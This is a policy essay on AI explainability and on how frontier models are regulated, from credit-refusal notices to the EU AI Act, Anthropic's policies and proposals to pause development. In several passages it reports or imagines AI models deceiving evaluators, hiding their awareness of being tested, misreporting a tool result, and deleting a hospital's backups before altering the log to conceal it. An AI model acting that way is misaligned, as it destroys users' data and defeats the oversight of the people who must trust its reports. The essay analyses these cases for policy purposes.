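Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may list "length of residence" as a reason in the notice without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The commentary also allows the lender to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either applicants who only just passed or all applicants.

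These methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 12 for time in the current job:

| | Income | Time in job | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 12 | |
| Average among those who just passed | 18 (8 more) | 15 (3 more) | Income |
| Average among all applicants | 20 (10 more) | 26 (14 more) | Time in job |

The lender could send either reason, even though anyone can read the whole scorecard, so rival explanations are not unique to neural networks. Unlike a scorecard, a network doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender that uses one also needs a method to divide the score among the inputs, and that method may misrepresent how the network produced the score.

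In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main US regulator of consumer credit, said in guidance that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the guidance. This duty is one of the few rules that can keep an opaque model out of use altogether, as Amodei noted about mortgages. The burden on lenders may be modest, since credit data mostly come in tables, where Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest.

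### A European right with an uncertain start

The GDPR right covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, although the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of a high-risk AI system. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

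This duty requires less knowledge of the network than the GDPR does. Suppose a bank employee considers an AI score together with an applicant's payslips and savings. The bank can explain how much the score mattered and what else the employee considered, without explaining how the network produced the score. The bank can therefore realistically comply, but its explanation may leave out what the applicant most wants to know.

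Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and delayed several deadlines, as Fazlioglu reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The European Commission had wanted the main rules for high-risk systems to start once technical standards were ready. The Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates instead, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For uses such as credit scoring, the date is 2 December 2027.

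It is unclear whether Article 86 applies before December 2027. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the parts of the Act that the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 may be among them, because it is in a different chapter from the main high-risk rules. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission's proposal also postponed the rules that determine which systems those are. Until December 2027, a refused applicant would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

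### What the EU asks of the most powerful models

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to look for dangers in advance, because nobody can list all the decisions the model will influence. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model using state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

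These duties concern the model's behavior, and developers can meet them without describing its mechanism. They are also weaker than a specification, because the developer does not have to show that any property holds for every input. The requirements are uneven as a result. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why CK was refused a €10 phone contract, but a developer does not have to explain how its model can break into company networks.

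The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Three documents set out its main demands on evaluation: Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) and its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to:

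- evaluate their models with high scientific and technical rigour;
- bring out a model's full abilities in tests, using at least the resources a likely misuser would have, and minimise the risk that the model deceives the testers;
- give evaluators adequate access, which may include activations, gradients (how small changes would affect the output), chains of thought and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards;
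- have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is demonstrably as safe as a comparable one or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts;
- leave a safety margin for the limits of their own assessments.

On paper, the Code goes beyond black-box testing, because access to activations and gradients is white-box access. How far it does so in practice is less certain. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reads the Code as giving outside evaluators this kind of access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes the list as access for a company's own evaluators and argues that outsiders should get the same. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper also reports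 that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

Apollo describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers removed the passages where the model reasoned that it was being tested. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An outsider with ordinary access could not have run this experiment, because it involves editing the model's reasoning. Apollo evaluates models for the leading companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, but the result supports its argument that access matters.

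The Code's requirements can also become stricter as methods improve. According to its text, companies will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out a risk. If developers start routinely using interpretability tools in their own audits, a company that relies only on black-box tests will find it harder to argue that it complies. But state-of-the-art methods cannot yet fully describe any large model, so the Code cannot sensibly require a full description.

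Article 55 has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After four months, it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will interpret "adequate access".

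### Early access in the United States

The US federal government has relied on an executive order and powers meant for other purposes. The order, from June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. It explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

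In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration was keeping details of its AI testing framework private. The public therefore cannot tell whether officials ask for test results, evidence about a model's internals or something else. A licensing system, by contrast, would normally tell applicants what they have to prove.

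Thirty days is enough time to run many tests but not to reverse engineer a large model. If working out the circuits behind each short prompt takes three hours, which is in line with Anthropic's estimate, someone working full time could get through about 60 prompts before the release. Early access also doesn't cover models that a company does not release, such as the main model in the attack on Hugging Face.

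California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers have considerable freedom to choose their evidence under the law, so their own policies matter more.

### What Anthropic accepts as evidence

One of the most detailed policies is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It describes several dangerous levels of ability and what a developer should be able to argue at each. For example, if an AI system has wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage, its developer should have a "strong argument" that the system will not make a later catastrophe much more likely.

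The policy lists four likely kinds of evidence for this argument. A company can restrict what its models can access, monitor them, show that they lack the skill to commit sabotage unnoticed, or show that they do not tend to deceive people. It could do all four without looking inside a network.

Anthropic's policy includes interpretability at a higher capability level, when AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that point, Anthropic plans assessments that "meaningfully" include mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability is one source of evidence among several, and no clause in the policy makes release depend on understanding how a model works.

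A weak argument does not automatically stop a release either. Anthropic previously promised to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has recommended that the whole industry make strong arguments, but it says it cannot promise to do so alone. It commits to delays only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads in building a highly capable model. It argues that if careful companies stop, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. That is a serious concern, but the policy leaves the final decision to judgement. The chief executive and one other senior official decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the argument depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose.

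### A chain of likely claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what such an assessment looks like. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, hidden tendency to act against their developers' intentions across many situations. Four narrower claims support it:

| Source of evidence | How likely a hidden tendency is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
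| Experience with training deliberately designed to go wrong | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Together, these reasons make a strong case only if they would not all fail at once, as with Butler and Finelli's multiple versions of flight software. Suppose each of the four sources of evidence would miss a misaligned model one time in five. If the misses are independent, all four miss it only one time in 625. If the sources share a blind spot, they could all miss it nearly one time in five. A tendency to behave well in tests could create such a blind spot, because it could mislead researchers about both earlier and current models. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

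Anthropic included interpretability work in an earlier report on sabotage risk but labelled it "exploratory". Capability tests have been more important, but they are becoming less useful. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models were scoring too high on the company's best tests of research tasks for the results to be informative. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

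In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. Reviewers in this position can find gaps in an argument, but they cannot test the model to check the evidence.

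Other companies' policies have a similar basis. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* linked safeguards to the abilities a model showed in evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* suggested in 2025 that automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning might be enough at first to guard against deception, but that developers might need other protections once models could reason effectively in ways nobody could monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that models are getting closer to that point.

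Companies can be more cautious than their policies require. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy allows it to do this whenever it thinks it appropriate. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. Anthropic's policy does not specify how well they must be able to do so.

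### Where rules assume too much

Some rules do depend on knowledge that people may not have. From December 2027, Article 13 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a system can properly understand its relevant abilities and limitations. Such understanding is realistic for a credit scorecard or a model like Caruana's, whose curves doctors can look at. It is much less realistic for a hiring tool built on a large language model, because its developer knows only the limitations found so far, and the person overseeing it cannot know more than that.

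Regulators could read these articles as requiring only knowledge of a system's tested accuracy and known faults. Tests would then replace an understanding of how the system works, as they already do under Article 55. That would be reasonable for a tool with a narrow task if the tests resemble its real use. If regulators instead required insight into how the system reaches its output, they would rule out most tools built on language models.

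The duty to minimise deception during tests is harder to read as a modest requirement. To tell whether it has succeeded, a company has to know how often its model recognises a test without mentioning it. Apollo reports that when Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its internal activity detected unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. Those tools can miss real cases and report false ones, so the true rate could be higher or lower. A company can show that it used the best available methods to look for this kind of deception, but it can't show how much remains.

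## Proposals for deciding when such systems may be used

Existing rules do not settle whether a company may release a model with one serious fault that nobody can explain. Suppose, as an invented case, that a new general-purpose model passes every behavioural test and researchers can label 96% of its neurons. In a supervised trial, it carries out a million tasks for a few customers. During one task, a hospital asks it to check some backup files, and it deletes them and alters the log to hide the deletion. Researchers rerun the task thousands of times, but the model never does this again and they cannot find a cause. May the company release the model, and who has to prove what?

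If the model fails once in a million trial tasks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 4.7 per million. If customers would give it 100 million tasks a year, the company should expect about 100 failures and can't rule out 470, even if real use resembles the trial. These figures don't show how bad the next failure would be. The model's other mistakes may be similar if it misread a file name, but they could be much worse if it had some aim of its own. An explanation of the first failure would therefore help people judge what else the model might do.

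### Rules that expect perfect explanations

A US Senate policy document suggested that opaque systems might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system operates. Dean Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that regulations expecting "perfect explainability" are "unlikely to age well". Besides his theoretical argument about systems that nobody designed, he relies on two premises: that careful engineering can make models very predictable without a full explanation, and that intelligent systems are inherently unpredictable and need some freedom to be so.

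The second premise confuses predicting exactly what a system will do with predicting that it will stay within certain rules. To reliably predict a strong chess program's next move, a person would have to be about as good at chess as the program, but anyone can predict that the move will be legal. The hospital needs the second kind of prediction, and a system's intelligence doesn't rule it out.

Ball is right about perfect explainability, but this does not settle the case. The company lacks an explanation of one harmful act, and explaining that would take far less than explaining the whole model. He also doesn't say how predictable a model must be before a company may release it.

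### Studying the whole instead of the parts

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, would probably not be impressed by labels on 96% of the neurons. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the search for mechanisms deserves much less money and effort. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists do not try to predict by following molecules. They also doubt that anyone can reduce terabytes of weights to an explanation short enough to grasp. Such a short explanation would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

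They also base their argument on the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. Those components explained the model's performance less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one for honesty, and to strengthen or weaken them directly. In this case, the company might check whether a pattern linked to deception was active when the model altered the log.

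Their argument about rare cases also applies to their own method, which finds a pattern for honesty by comparing many examples and so may miss an unusual kind of dishonesty. It also can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. Since May 2025, Anthropic's researchers have partly explained individual strange acts, such as the model that reported 491 when its tool had returned 492. The company needs this kind of explanation, and the search for mechanisms no longer looks misguided for that purpose.

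### Making interpretability outpace capability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He argued that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model would try to behave well, and he compared relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. He hoped for a "brain scan" that would very likely find faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power, and thought it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how the most powerful systems work.

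Yet he did not want governments to require such scans, since nobody knew what a law should specify. He proposed instead that companies disclose how they use interpretability before a release. Under this proposal, the company with the unexplained act would have to publish what its tools had and had not found, and could then go ahead with the release.

The timetable is a problem for this plan. Amodei expected the brain scan in 5 to 10 years, which means 2030 at the earliest, and extremely capable AI as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped that limits on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, which they could use to work on interpretability. But a two-year delay from 2027 ends in 2029, before the earliest date for the scan. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In December 2026, its interpretability team still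 did not consider its monitoring tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Outside tests, inside evaluators and a wait

By November 2026 Amodei also wanted the law to slow capability down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he would require:

- companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
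- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, or training and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable;
- independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access;
- companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors;
- legislation moderates the pace of progress across the industry.

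The wait before using a model for AI research would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). It would not by itself delay a release to customers.

Under this plan, the company would probably have to report the deleted backups. Evaluators could examine the records and perhaps the model itself, and the government could then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Ninety days might be long enough to investigate one act, though it is far too short to understand a large model.

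A confidential draft bill that Anthropic had earlier shown to members of Congress gave the government much less power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls.

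One deleted backup would not meet this standard. A block would be even harder to justify if the fault were unexplained, because nobody could foresee what it would lead to next, so the company would benefit from not understanding the fault. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the draft set an enormously high bar (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

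Other critics think even the November plan is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks a driver who cannot see the edge should stop, and that Amodei is only proposing to slow from 90 to 85 km/h. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. Häggström supposes that AI systems improving their successors might reach a critical level after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, and six 90-day waits would add about a year and a half.

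In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Amodei's premise that the right choices can make the risks very small. He says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe, careful management will not be enough.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has the opposite complaint. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks argues that testing and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion, but 40% at one that brings in $50 million.

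Sacks had also criticised the October draft for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thinks this limit would eventually cover startups far from the frontier. That is a good reason to update the limit as computing gets cheaper, but a weaker reason to have no rule. VandeHei and Allen add that small models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

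The suspicion of self-interest is most convincing when it concerns particular clauses. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws and allowed companies to pay their own evaluators, though the pay could not depend on the results. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, objects to this but still wants regulation, and doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

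Sacks proposes instead that the companies act by themselves. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, likewise said that the companies are responsible for making AI safe. On this view, the company in the example would decide for itself. Amodei answers that one careless company can put the public at risk, even if the others are careful.

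### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want developers to prove mathematically that their systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes this approach, which has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. The proof may also give an upper limit on the probability of failure.

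Suppose a neural network recommends insulin doses for a patient whose blood glucose is 10 millimoles per litre. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers glucose by between 1 and 3 millimoles per litre, and the specification requires glucose to stay at 4 or above. In the worst case, a dose of d units leaves glucose at 10 − 3d, which is at least 4 if d is no more than 2. The verifier can therefore approve any dose up to 2 units without any information about how the network computed it.

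But exercise can make the body more sensitive to insulin. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 4 after a long run, 2 units will bring it down to 2, which is dangerously low. The proof is still valid, but it relies on a world model that is wrong in this case.

For the hospital, a checker could block the deletion of any file that has no second copy. The company could then prevent that act without explaining it. However, whatever caused the act might also cause others that nobody has written a rule against.

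Critics therefore consider the world model and the specification the hard parts. Großmann separates several difficulties in specifying what an AI system should do: deciding what people want from it, finding out what its actions will lead to, and keeping up as people's values change. Großmann imagines an AI system that improves a protein interaction for a drug company. The work is harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, which makes the same ability dangerous. A world model from before the pathogen was known would not have included it.

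AI systems can now find computer-checked proofs of very hard results, as OpenAI's did in October 2026 when it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This ability makes the verifier's job easier, but it does not show whether a world model is true. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore promising for insulin pumps or power grids, where engineers already have good models, but much less promising for a chatbot that advises millions of people, because nobody has a mathematical model of how they will react.

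### The case for stopping

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also wants proof, but thinks nobody can provide it. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that people can understand an explanation of an advanced system's decision only if it is simplified, and that a simplified explanation is no longer completely accurate. He concludes that people cannot fully verify such systems, and has since argued that nobody should build superintelligence without proof that people can control it.

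Yampolskiy sets too high a standard for explanations. The insulin example shows that people can sometimes guarantee a property without explaining the decision. An explanation can also leave out most of a network and still be accurate about the part that matters. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for open-ended systems, since neither explanations nor proofs currently cover everything these systems might do.

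In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that companies grow their models without understanding them, so training can produce aims that nobody chose. In their view, a superintelligent system with such aims would probably have no reason to keep people alive, and would be able to defeat them. People could not learn from the first failure because nobody would survive it. They therefore want an international ban on developing more powerful AI, with inspectors monitoring any group of more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

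They care less about whether the company may release its current model than about whether it may train a stronger one. Explaining the deleted backups would not reassure them much either. Yudkowsky has warned that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts may teach it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Their conclusion depends on great confidence about systems that do not exist yet. The evidence from current models is mixed. Some have attacked real organisations, but newer Claude models rarely did so in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, possibly because they recognised the tests. The institute that Soares and Yudkowsky work for wants development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann objects that no one can solve this problem once and for all, because the world in which AI systems operate keeps changing. If so, a pause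 that waited for a final solution would never end.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The headline suggests one objection, that the ban would cover systems people already use. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes the bill as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

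### What waiting costs, and who could enforce it

Delaying the use of such systems can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

Suppose the model in the example would save 1,000 lives a month, and the company holds it back for six months to look for the cause of the deletion. During the delay, 6,000 people die whom the model would have saved. If the danger is an accident that would kill 10 million people, the delay still saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 0.06 percentage points. If the investigation finds nothing and leads to no new safeguards, the delay does not lower that chance at all. The case for waiting therefore depends on what people can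 learn or build in that time.

A pause also has to bind everyone who could build such a system. Governments have some advantages in enforcing one, because few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres use too much electricity to hide easily. But a fixed limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a developer needs 1/27 as much. No one can recall weights that people have already downloaded, either.

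Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that such a system would be as deadly to the state that built it as to everyone else, so every government has a reason to support a ban. This argument can win support for a ban only from governments that believe the system would be that dangerous.

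Other proposals would prepare governments to slow development without committing them to stop. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would be useful to people who disagree about when to slow down, but the letter leaves that decision for later.

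Britain has proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which it will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Under these terms, other countries might learn about the deleted backups. The principle that people must always control AI would not settle whether the company could release the model unless governments also agreed on what counts as control. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the principle.

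On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI wants companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is far beyond their understanding. A company that accepted this warning could not treat good test results as sufficient.

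### Disagreements about facts and about risk

One way to separate these disagreements is to imagine that researchers trace the deletion to a harmless confusion that they can fix and test for. None of these people has discussed this case, so the answers below are inferences from their arguments.

| Proposal | Who has to show what | Would the explanation matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | The company shows that the model is predictable enough | It would help, but he would not require it |
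| Hendrycks and Hiscott | The company shows that the model meets safety objectives | Less than broad measurements of the model |
| Amodei's November plan | The company discloses risks, outsiders test, and the government decides | Yes, it could justify a release |
| Anthropic's October draft | The government shows a foreseeable, imminent and very large danger | Little, since the government probably could not block the model anyway |
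| Guaranteed safe AI | The developer proves that the specification holds | No, because the proof need not depend on it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nobody can yet show enough to justify building stronger systems | No, because they fear later systems more |

Some of these positions should change depending on whether researchers can understand models in time, which is a question of fact. Hendrycks and Hiscott would have less reason to call the search misguided if interpretability tools began to predict rare failures reliably. If the tools kept failing on stronger models, Amodei would have to rely on other evidence. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Other factual questions include whether rivals would respect a pause and whether small models can do great harm.

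Even if everyone accepted that the model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault, Sacks could still leave the decision to the company, and Yampolskiy could still demand proof of safety. They disagree about what should happen by default when nobody knows whether the model is safe. The public bears the risk of undiscovered faults if the government has to prove danger, but if the company has to prove safety, it loses sales and patients may wait longer for treatments.

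The public has some reason to want a say in these decisions. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. These results don't show which guardrails people want or what they would give up for them.

Liability law also determines who pays when the cause of harm is unknown. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants AI companies to be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. The hospital might then have to show that the company was careless, which is difficult when nobody knows why the model deleted the files. Under strict liability, which US courts apply to activities such as blasting with explosives, the company would have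 to pay even if it had been careful. That would give it a reason to find the cause or delay the release. Strict liability would not be enough for the worst cases, because no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people.
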